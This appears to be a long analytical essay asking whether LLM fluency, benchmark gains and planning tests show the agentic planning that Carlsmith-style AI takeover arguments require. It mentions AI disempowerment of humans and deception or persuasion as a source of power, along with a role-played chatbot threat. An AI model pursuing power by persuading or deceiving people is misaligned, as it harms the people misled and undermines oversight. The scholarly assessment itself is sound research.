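People normally hear fluent sentences only from other people, who also have knowledge and goals. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) argues that this experience leads people to wrongly assume that whatever is good at language must be good at thinking. The paper distinguishes two kinds of linguistic competence. *Formal* competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing to write "the keys to the cabinet are" rather than "is". *Functional* competence is the ability to use language to achieve things in the world, which draws on reasoning, knowledge, social understanding and the ability to keep track of a situation.

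Their evidence that language and thought can be separate comes from neuroscience. Brain imaging shows a network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, that becomes active when people listen to, read or produce sentences. The same areas do not respond when people do arithmetic, reason logically, read computer code or work out what someone else is thinking. People with global aphasia have lost almost all of their language, usually after a stroke, but some can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect, and handle complicated social situations.

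Aphasia shows that thought can survive without language. The argument against inferring planning from fluent speech depends on the reverse, that language can survive without much thought. Mahowald and colleagues have less evidence of this in humans, but they mention semantic dementia, a degenerative disease in which people lose knowledge of the world, such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, but can still speak.

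*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) also objects that separate mechanisms in an adult brain don't show that language and thought develop separately. Mahowald and colleagues partly agree. They note that babies learn new categories more easily when they hear names for them, and that children who gain access to language late are also late in learning to reason about other people. So they don't claim that functional competence is out of reach for a system that learns from text.

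Evidence about brains may also transfer poorly to neural networks. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) looks for the same division in language models by identifying the parts of each network responsible for particular tasks. The parts for formal tasks overlapped little with those for functional tasks, but the parts for different formal tasks also overlapped little with each other, so the models had no obvious counterpart to the human language network.

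The performance of language models is better evidence. By 2023, a model that had learned from about as many words as a child might hear scored 86% on a test of English grammar, against 89% for humans. Much larger models were still unreliable at using language. GPT-4 could multiply small numbers but not large ones. Some researchers had tested language models on stories in which someone moves an object while another character is away, and announced that the models could track other people's beliefs. When critics added simple controls, such as having someone tell the absent character about the move, the models did worse than chance.

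These failures are in the past, and developers have since trained models directly on mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. Mahowald and colleagues expected something like this. They argued that next-word prediction was enough for formal competence but probably not for functional competence, and that developers would add specialised training or separate modules. The distinction doesn't depend on any one failure, because passing a reasoning test is evidence about a model's reasoning that its grammar didn't provide.

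Language models' mastery of grammar gives some support to the premise that agentic AI is near. Many linguists had argued that no system could learn the hierarchical structure of sentences from word statistics alone, and according to Mahowald and colleagues, few practitioners predicted how well language models would learn it. Anyone who expected them to fail for that reason now has reason to be less sure of similar claims about planning.

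### Dialogue as role play

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds give another reason for caution. A developer typically starts the text with a description of a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as such an assistant would. Shanahan and colleagues suggest describing this as role play. If a chatbot writes that it wants to survive, it is writing what a character of that kind would say, and its training data includes fiction with many such characters.

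They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who says "I've thought of something" has usually picked an object and answers questions about it. A language model can write the same sentence without having picked anything. If the user gives up and asks for the answer several times from the same point in the conversation, the model may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier replies. The dialogue suggests that the model chose an object in advance, when it may not have. A chatbot may likewise announce a plan without having decided anything beyond the sentence it is writing.

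Role play doesn't rule out planning, though. To play a chess grandmaster convincingly over a whole game, a system has to find very good moves, and it may have to look ahead to find them. But most conversations don't test whether a character's plan would work, so imitated planning can be mistaken for real planning. Shanahan and colleagues also warn that a role-played threat could be as harmful as a sincere one if the system can send messages or use other software.

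### Goals as useful descriptions

Interpretationists in the philosophy of mind hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them to it explains and predicts its behaviour well. They therefore reject the sharp distinction between having a goal and behaving exactly as if one had it. Daniel Dennett, who defended a well-known version of this view, gives the example of a chess program, whose next move an opponent can often predict by supposing that it wants to capture the queen.

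Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply this view to language models. They first consider the idea that a model is like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written. Even a new sentence could get its meaning from the human texts the model was trained on. This idea has trouble with a model that invents a name for a new thing and keeps using it, because no human author used that name for that thing and the model can't have inherited the connection. If the model had beliefs, desires and intentions, they would explain how it does this, and an interpretationist can readily accept that it has them.

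Lederman and Mahowald stress that, according to interpretationism, very simple creatures can have beliefs and desires without being conscious or intelligent. That makes the view easier to apply to ChatGPT but less informative about the kind of agent Carlsmith fears, because having desires would not show that a system can make long plans.

Interpretationism also leaves open which goal to ascribe. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to argue for a tax and then against it, and it does both equally well. The hypothesis that it wants to do what the user asks predicts both replies, while the hypothesis that it wants the tax predicts only the first. An interpretationist should prefer the hypothesis that predicts both, and so may agree with Shanahan and colleagues that the opinions belong to a character.

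In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether language models represent the world internally and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They argue that the models meet several philosophical theories' conditions for representation. They find some suggestive evidence of stable dispositions to act, mainly from games, but call the data inconclusive. Simon Goldstein also co-wrote *AI Survival Stories*, so his caution here doesn't come from dismissing the risk.

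### Agency in five dimensions

Dung discusses agency in a footnote to his argument for near-term disempowerment and at length in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024). There he proposes that agency has five dimensions, and that one system can score higher than another on some and lower on others.

| Dimension | What a high score requires | A chatbot without tools or lasting memory |
|---|---|---|
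| Goal-directedness | Choosing actions by the value of their expected outcomes | Minimal: accurate text prediction is the goal that best describes a large base model |
| Autonomy | Starting to act unprompted, and learning new behaviour from the world | Absent, because it waits for a prompt |
| Efficacy | Changing the physical world without human help | Absent, because it only gives people text |
| Planning | Coherent plans over long periods | Severely limited, because it carries nothing from one conversation to the next |
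| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and reflecting on one's own reasons | No verdict from Dung |

Dung adopts Dennett's view of minimal goal-directedness, on which even bacteria have goals, but he requires more for a high score. A system with *goal-directed control* represents possible outcomes, their value and which actions lead to them, and it picks the action with the best expected result. A system with *habitual control* has only learned which actions tend to work well in which situations.

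Psychologists use outcome devaluation to distinguish goal-directed action from habit in animals. They train a rat to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, make that food unpleasant by pairing it with illness. If the rat presses less when it next meets the lever, before it can learn that pressing is no longer worthwhile, it must have connected the lever with the food and the food with its new value. A rat that acts from habit keeps pressing. Ordinary conversation lacks a comparable test because users seldom change what the system should aim for and then check whether its next move changes accordingly.

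Dung's account of planning draws on the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who holds that a planner needs a learned sensitivity to instrumental value. This means that it pursues one result because that result makes a later, more desirable one possible. Reinforcement learning tends to produce this sensitivity because it trains a program to maximise its total reward over many steps. A game-playing program, for example, learns to pass up an immediate gain that would lead to a larger loss later. Butlin also argues that programs that learn a model of what each action leads to act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of their actions. Dung replies that this amounts only to goal-directed control, and that philosophers usually expect more of an agent that acts for reasons, such as beliefs and perhaps the ability to reflect on them.

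On Butlin's account, a language model's training is better evidence of whether it plans than its conversation is. Pre-training scores each token prediction separately, which gives little direct reason to expect the model to be sensitive to later results. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks does give such a reason, because the reward may depend on a step taken thousands of tokens earlier. Two models could converse equally well even if only one was trained in a way that rewarded preparing for later steps.

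Dung sets a lower minimum for planning than Carlsmith does. On Dung's account, a system has a minimal capacity to plan if it has learned that certain early steps lead to better results later, even if it doesn't use a model of the world to work out why. Carlsmith requires the system to behave much like one that uses such a model to choose its actions. Training by reinforcement learning is therefore better evidence of planning than fluency is, but it doesn't prove that a system plans in Carlsmith's sense.

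### Human-level intelligence without goals

Some scholars draw a much bolder conclusion from what language models write. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, argues that it does. The four researchers, two of them philosophers, work at the University of California San Diego. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that this conclusion follows "by reasonable standards" once people clear up some confusions and stop favouring humans in the comparison.

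In an article for the university, Johnson presents their argument as an answer to the question Alan Turing posed in 1950. Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. In a 2025 experiment by other researchers at the same university, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona.

Chen and colleagues also rely on stronger evidence than conversation, including performance in mathematics and science. But their conclusion is about intelligence. They accept that present language models do not form their own goals or start acting without a prompt, and argue that a system that only answers questions could still be intelligent. Even if they are right, this doesn't show whether any existing system meets Carlsmith's condition of agentic planning.

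Their call for equal treatment is a reasonable warning against prejudice, but the same words can still be better evidence of planning in a person than in a machine. As far as anyone knows, an ordinary person can't discuss next year's holiday sensibly without some ability to plan. A language model has learned from a great many such discussions, so it has another way to produce the same sentences.

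### How far fluency should move a probability

The effect of that other explanation is easiest to see in numbers. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.2 that a certain AI system plans well, and then has a long, fluent conversation with it. They think such a conversation has a probability of 0.95 if the system plans well and 0.8 if it doesn't. Bayes' theorem gives

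$$P(\text{plans} \mid \text{fluent}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.8} \approx 0.23$$

The conversation hardly changes anything, because the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. Now suppose that, instead of talking to the system, they give it a planning test that good planners pass with probability 0.8 and other systems with probability 0.1. If it passes,

$$P(\text{plans} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.67$$

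If the system fails the test, the probability that it plans drops to about 0.05. A fluent conversation beforehand would raise that only to about 0.06, assuming that fluency and the test result are independent given whether the system plans.

The most important figure is the 0.8 chance that a system that plans poorly will still talk fluently. Before language models existed, a reasonable estimate might have been 0.05, since the only fluent speakers anyone had met were humans. With that estimate, the same conversation would raise the probability that the system plans well from 0.2 to about 0.83, which is why Turing's game once looked like a demanding test. Systems such as GPT-4 then combined fluent talk with poor planning, which weakened fluency as evidence of planning in any later system.

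Fluent conversation would be stronger evidence of planning if imitation were less able to explain it. A developer could remove plans and strategic discussion from the training text and see whether the model still produced good plans. An experimenter could also set up a conversation in which the usual reply fails and only a reply chosen for its effect several turns later succeeds, or change the system's objective halfway through, as in the experiments with rats. If a good planner passed this kind of planning test with probability 0.7 and other systems passed with probability 0.2, a pass would raise the probability that the system is a good planner from 0.2 to about 0.47.

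### Persuasion as a source of power

Conversation bears more directly on another of Carlsmith's conditions, advanced capability, because persuasion is one of the skills that bring power. Dung points out that a system unable to act on the world directly could still cause great harm by deceiving people who can. Persuasion takes place in the conversation itself, so researchers can observe the skill without having to infer it.

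*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that measured this ability between October 2025 and May 2026. The researchers analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI system without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

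The researchers sought strong human opponents. They held a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited about the best tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions, and let them choose the issues. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

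| Human persuaders | Preparation and pay | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | No preparation, £12 an hour | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | Three hours of practice, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research, prizes up to £1,000 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues, £140 an hour | 6.9 | 5.9 |

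The shifts are relative to the comparison group. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each individual persuader's effect in the first two experiments, and none was reliably above the AI average.

They then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

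Limiting the AI had a much larger effect. It had been sending messages averaging 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with the size of the shift in opinion. The number of accurate claims correlated less closely, and people were poor at noticing which claims were false. The limit changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

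The AI won because it could produce far more material in the same conversation. Word for word, it was about as good as very good debaters, which counts against the more alarming interpretation that it won by reading people's weaknesses and steering them with superior strategy. Producing more material is still an advantage, since no developer has to slow a system down to human speed, and software can hold many conversations at once.

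The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People who had talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

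The effects had faded when the researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026. Among those who answered the policy questions, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

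Hackenburg and colleagues come close to showing that AI meets Carlsmith's condition of outperforming the best humans, but only in short text conversations between strangers. Their result goes well beyond the limited success at deception that Baum reported in 2024. They did not test politicians, negotiators, experienced salespeople or anyone the listener already knew and trusted, and humans could have an advantage in spoken conversation. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also a far smaller decision than handing over money or authority that someone would miss.

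The experiments provide little evidence about planning because the researchers chose the goal, matched the system with each person and told it which method of persuasion to use. An AI system seeking power would have to decide whom to persuade, of what and in what order, and then use the support it gained over months.

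## Benchmark gains and abilities that appear with scale

For most skills other than persuasion, researchers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Dung and other philosophers who took GPT-4 as evidence that more dangerous systems would follow relied on the fact that scores on many benchmarks rose steadily as models grew, and that some abilities seemed to appear only in the largest models.

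*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) is the standard collection of such abilities. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. When plotted against model size, scores stay near random guessing and then rise sharply.

One example of an ability that appears with scale is three-digit arithmetic. The smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the 13-billion-weight version was the first to score clearly higher. Another example is Word in Context, a test in which a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion weights, its full size, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was to blame. Google's PaLM, which shared the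 basic design, then beat chance at 540 billion weights, so GPT-3's developers had blamed the design too early.

Wei and colleagues also count techniques that help only large models as abilities that appear with scale. For example, asking models to write out intermediate steps before answering improved their results on mathematical word problems only when they had more than roughly 100 billion weights.

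The size at which an ability appears can vary between models. A version of PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and another Google model, LaMDA, did no better than chance despite being more than twice as large. Better data may explain the difference. An ability can therefore appear earlier than a projection based on model size suggests. Wei and colleagues also warn that some abilities may never emerge, and that others may emerge but level off below the standard people want.

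### All-or-nothing scoring

Suppose a test asks for a five-symbol answer and gives a point only if all five symbols are correct. If a model gets each symbol right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it scores a point with probability $p^5$.

| Accuracy per symbol | Average number of correct symbols | Share of fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.08 |
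| 0.7 | 3.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.59 |

Accuracy per symbol rises in equal steps, but the score stays close to zero and then increases sharply. A researcher who saw only the last column might think the model had suddenly learned something.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps arose in this way. They started from the scaling laws, on which the error per token falls smoothly as models grow. If $N$ is the number of weights, $L$ the length of the answer, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants with $\alpha$ negative, then

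$$p(N) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right), \qquad \text{score}(N) \approx p(N)^L$$

The score can rise sharply even when $p$ rises gradually. The number of wrong symbols, about $L(1-p)$, falls gradually over the same range.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on models from the GPT-3 family with two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Performance jumped with scale when they scored whole answers, but the jump disappeared when they scored the same answers by the number of symbols that needed correcting. Small test sets also contributed to the apparent jump. A model with an accuracy of 0.3 per symbol gets about one five-symbol answer in 400 right, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. When the researchers generated many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

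Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 tasks from which Wei and colleagues had taken several examples. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. For the LaMDA models, jumps under the second rule disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities. Combining the tasks with some 40 scoring rules and 10 model families gives tens of thousands of cases in which a jump could appear by chance.

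"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) deliberately made an ability seem to appear suddenly. The paper trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct images, and reconstruction improved gradually with size. The sudden jump appeared when the paper counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in a score is poor evidence of a sudden change in the model, though they stressed that they had not ruled out emergent abilities in language models. Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem with scores. They found that the probability of the correct answer improved in small models whose scores were still at chance, but that alone did not let them predict the size at which the score would rise.

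### Jumps that remain under finer measures

If the scoring method explained every jump in benchmark performance, no jumps should remain under a continuous measure. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for exceptions in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared them by their error at predicting text rather than by size. Models with the same prediction error did about equally well on 12 benchmarks, whether they had reached that error through more weights or more text.

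On eight of the benchmarks, performance improved from the start. On the other four, which were examination questions and mathematical word problems, no model did better than guessing until its prediction error had fallen to about 2.2. Du and colleagues then rescored the two sets of examination questions by the probability the model gave to the correct answer. This continuous measure also stayed flat until the same point.

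The Brier score did improve before that point, but this may not mean that the models had learned any answers. Lower Brier scores are better. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option scores 1.5 on average, while one that spreads its confidence evenly scores 0.75, even though it is no better at picking the right answer. Du and colleagues therefore have a good answer to the claim that finer scoring always removes the threshold. But their graphs show that scores rose gradually after the threshold rather than jumping.

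Researchers have found more abrupt changes inside very small models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed models with 14 million to 410 million weights through training. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers that the prompt had started to repeat. The probability of the correct number stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model.

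At that moment the model had also learned new attention patterns, which determine what earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. Baherwani and colleagues inserted these patterns into the copy saved just before the jump and recovered most of the missing performance, which no choice of scoring rule could explain. However, the models were tiny by current standards, and continuing a sequence is far simpler than planning.

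The timing of such changes also depends on luck. Baherwani and colleagues used Pythia, a collection of models with ten training runs at each size, each starting from different random weights. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but some smaller ones never learned it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes the same pattern for addition with longer numbers than those in the training examples. At many sizes, the models split into a successful group and an unsuccessful one, so a graph with one model per size could show either a jump or steady progress.

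This suggests how both sides can be right. If 10% of training runs produce an ability at one model size, 50% at the next and 90% at a third, the average improves steadily even though each model either has the ability or lacks it. But a company can rarely afford to train its largest model many times, so it may be surprised by a change that would look gradual if averaged over a hundred runs at each size.

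### Surprise or extrapolation

If abilities appear suddenly, the failure of today's models at planning is only weak evidence that the next ones will fail. This supports the near-term premise, since agentic AI could arrive early and without warning. But it doesn't make arrival by 2070 probable, because an ability that nobody can predict may also never appear.

Smooth progress supports the premise differently, by letting researchers extend a trend to estimate a date. To do this, they need a continuous measure of planning itself, but the scaling laws describe only text prediction. If progress on a planning measure is slow, they also have to accept that result. So a philosopher who appeals to sudden abilities to explain away current failures can't also use a steady trend to predict when planning will arrive.

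Schaeffer thought his result could ease one common fear about AI. He told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". His result is reassuring only if someone is measuring how well systems perform the individual steps of a task. In many practical tasks, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, because a plan with one fatal mistake fails. If a plan has 50 steps and no chance to correct an error, a system that gets each step right with probability 0.9 completes it about once in 200 attempts. At 0.99 it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 0.999 about 95%. Smooth improvement at single steps could therefore produce a working planner suddenly. A real system may notice and repair its mistakes, which would let it succeed with less reliable steps.

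### The benchmark record since GPT-4

The results available to philosophers in 2023 now look modest. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that OpenAI's researchers celebrated around 2021 when a model scored 55% on a test of simple word problems, on which children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. By 2023, OpenAI's best model could do that test easily and scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance test.

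The research institute Epoch AI has since used much harder, original mathematics problems in its FrontierMath benchmark, whose top level, Tier 4, is of research difficulty. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. The Decoder reported later results in *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* and *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September 2026, OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 97.6%.

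| Model | Tier 4 score | Set of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | about 5% | Original |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 19% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 31% | Original |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | about 75% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 88% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.6% | Corrected |

The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported soon afterwards, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), that Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem still unsolved by AI. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

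In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of all its problems, so scores from before and after the correction are not directly comparable. If those errors had made 42% of Tier 4 problems impossible to answer correctly, a perfect system would have scored 58% on the original set. A score of 5% would then correspond to about 9% of the sound problems, and GPT-5.2 Pro's 31% to about 53%. On that assumption, the correction explains a good part of the apparent jump after GPT-5.2 Pro but very little of the total rise since July 2025.

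A single benchmark also makes progress look more sudden than it is. Scores hardly move while the problems are too hard for every model, rise quickly once models begin to solve them, and level off when almost all are solved. Epoch's Capabilities Index avoids much of this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index in March 2023, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Scores rose about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1 and about 16 a year between GPT-5 and Astra. Progress became faster after 2024, but the index shows no jump as sudden as the one from 5% to 97.6%.

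The index therefore gives more support to extrapolating from past progress than to expecting sudden jumps, at least for general ability. But no level on the index corresponds to planning well enough to disempower anyone, so if we extended the trend to 2070, we still wouldn't know what a system with the predicted score could do.

### Earlier claims about missing reasoning

In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed chess and challenging mathematics among the tasks on which even the largest models did no better than chance. A year later, Bubeck and colleagues still thought GPT-4 was weak at new proofs. Many critics went further and concluded that language models lacked some capacity for reasoning that more training would not give them.

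Progress in mathematics has refuted the broad form of that claim. The best evidence comes from problems that no human had solved, rather than from benchmarks. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI's announcement that an internal version of Astra had solved ten problems in fields from group theory to sphere packing. The company says the computation for all ten solutions would cost customers about $2,000 at the prices for one of its earlier models. The model also wrote each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

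A Lean check rules out a gap in the reasoning, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem. OpenAI also chose which results to announce, and one of its researchers said the model had failed on other major problems. The ten results therefore show what the system can do but not how often it succeeds. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark that could measure that. Its 68 problems were still open in August 2026, and every system gets the same fixed budget to prove or disprove them.

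OpenAI has since claimed several hundred more results. Mint reports that these include a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of open questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The company has warned that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors.

Some sceptics made the narrower claim that a model trained only to predict text would never reason well, however large it became. Astra's success doesn't test this claim, because developers now also use reinforcement learning. But the claim matters little for the near-term premise, which doesn't require developers to rely on prediction alone.

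The record is also a reason to discount similar claims about planning, but only partly. Answers that could be checked quickly helped in mathematics, and plans in politics or business don't have them.

### Remembered answers and faulty tests

A model can do well on a benchmark because its training text contained the questions and their answers. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) argued that this made it impossible to tell whether a model had learned a general method or was relying on memory, since benchmarks came from the internet and companies did not disclose their training data. Open mathematical problems largely avoid this difficulty because there was no solution to memorize, but it remains serious for benchmarks built from public material.

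The clearest example is SWE-benchVerified, a set of 500 real bugs from public software projects. A model receives the code and a description of the bug, and it passes if its fix satisfies automated tests. Companies used the results to advertise their models' programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured that ability well, partly because leading models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training.

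OpenAI's audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A capable programmer who had never seen the original fixes might therefore score no more than about 84%.

Memorization raises scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two defects can also combine. If a test requires a detail that the description omits, a model that remembers the original repair may pass where a better programmer fails. Gains near the top of such a benchmark are therefore weak evidence of better programming.

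### Which scores bear on planning

Even a benchmark without faults or leaked answers measures only what its tasks require. A test is valid to the extent that its score reflects the ability people use it to judge. A typical benchmark question states the goal, supplies the relevant information and ends when the system gives an answer. But someone carrying out a plan in the world has to find out what matters, act on incomplete information and change course when other people respond.

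Carlsmith's condition of advanced capability and his condition of agentic planning therefore draw on these results very differently.

| Evidence | Advanced capability | Agentic planning |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Word in Context and examination questions | Skills that research and engineering need | Almost none |
| FrontierMath and open problems | Strong for mathematics, a part of scientific research | Some, within a world of fixed rules |
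| SWE-bench Verified | Moderate for programming, weakened by the audit | Some, if the model has to search, edit and test over several steps |
| Epoch's Capabilities Index | Broad progress across many skills | None that can be separated from the other skills |

Mathematical research deserves more weight than the exams that philosophers cited in 2023. A long proof often needs an intermediate result that only becomes useful many steps later, and choosing it for that later use resembles planning. But a system might also find the result by trying many familiar techniques, and we can't tell from a correct proof which it did. The rules of mathematics also stay the same, and no opponent tries to stop the system. A system that plans in this setting is closer to AlphaGo than to the strategist Carlsmith describes, although mathematics is a far larger field than one board game.

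A repair on SWE-bench may involve a short plan, such as finding the cause of a fault before changing the code. The developer usually gives the model a program that lets it open files and run commands, so the score reflects the model and the program together. The score is also based on whether the final code passed, and a pass could come from careful foresight or from repeated trial and error. Tests such as ARC-AGI-3, whose puzzles require a system to discover the rules and the goal through its own actions, give more direct evidence about planning.

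## Controlled tests of planning

The most direct tests of planning use small artificial worlds in which a program can check every step. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, built these worlds to compare their own programs. Blocksworld, one of the simplest, has a table, some blocks and a hand that holds one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of that block. It can then put the block on the table or on another block that has nothing on top.

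A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and the permitted actions. Suppose a red block stands on a blue one, a yellow block stands on an orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. The shortest plan has four steps:

1. Take yellow off orange.
2. Put yellow on the table.
3. Pick up orange.
4. Stack orange on red.

To check a plan, a computer treats each state as a set of facts, such as "the hand is empty". An action $a$ has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can carry it out. It makes some facts true, $\text{add}(a)$, and others false, $\text{del}(a)$. If its preconditions hold in state $s$, the action leads to the state

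$$\gamma(s, a) = \left(s \setminus \text{del}(a)\right) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the final state satisfies the goal. A tester can check both conditions without judging whether the plan sounds sensible. Relying on that kind of judgment was the weakness of Bubeck and colleagues' informal conversations with GPT-4.

### Familiar words and disguised words

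Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues turned such problems into a benchmark for language models. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules in ordinary English, gives one solved example and asks the model for a plan. GPT-4, added after its release, solved 206 of 600 Blocksworld problems (34.3%), which had only three to five blocks each. It solved the problem above with two unnecessary steps, which the checker allows. A companion study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), gave 50 people one problem each from the same set, and 39 found a valid plan.

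PlanBench also tests simpler skills. Given a description of a state and a series of permitted actions, GPT-4 correctly named the resulting state in only 31.8% of cases. Under Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning, this result is at least as important as the score for whole plans, because a system that can't predict what a few actions will do has no reliable model for choosing between them.

The researchers then disguised the problems. "Pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and "the hand is empty" became "harmony". The prompt still stated all the rules, and the problems had the same structure. Without a solved example, GPT-4 solved one of the 600 problems, down from 210. With random strings instead of words, it solved none.

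Changing the names does not affect a program that plans from the rules, because the program never uses what the names mean, but it removes the words that trigger recall in a system that relies on how people write about stacking blocks. GPT-4's drop in performance is therefore much more likely if it was mostly recalling, as Valmeekam and colleagues concluded, than if it was planning from the rules.

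Unfamiliar words were probably not the main obstacle for GPT-4. In later work, the same group told it how to translate the disguised words back into the familiar ones, and it still solved only 10% of the problems. If the words had been the main obstacle, the translation should have restored much more of the original score. People also think with meanings and would probably do worse at "feasting" one object from another, but the human volunteers saw only the familiar words, so the study didn't measure how much worse.

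### Reasoning models and harder problems

OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, did much better on these problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested a preview version within a week of its release in September 2024. It solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% of those with random strings. The best ordinary language model had solved 62.6% of the plain problems, and none had reached 5% on the disguised ones.

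Familiar words can't explain a score of 37.3% on random strings, so pure recall was already a much weaker explanation. But the preview version solved only 23.6% of 110 plain problems that needed at least 20 steps. Of 100 problems made impossible by adding a contradictory condition to the goal, it identified 27 as impossible and wrote complete, useless plans for 54. It also cost about $42 per 100 problems, while Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 original problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

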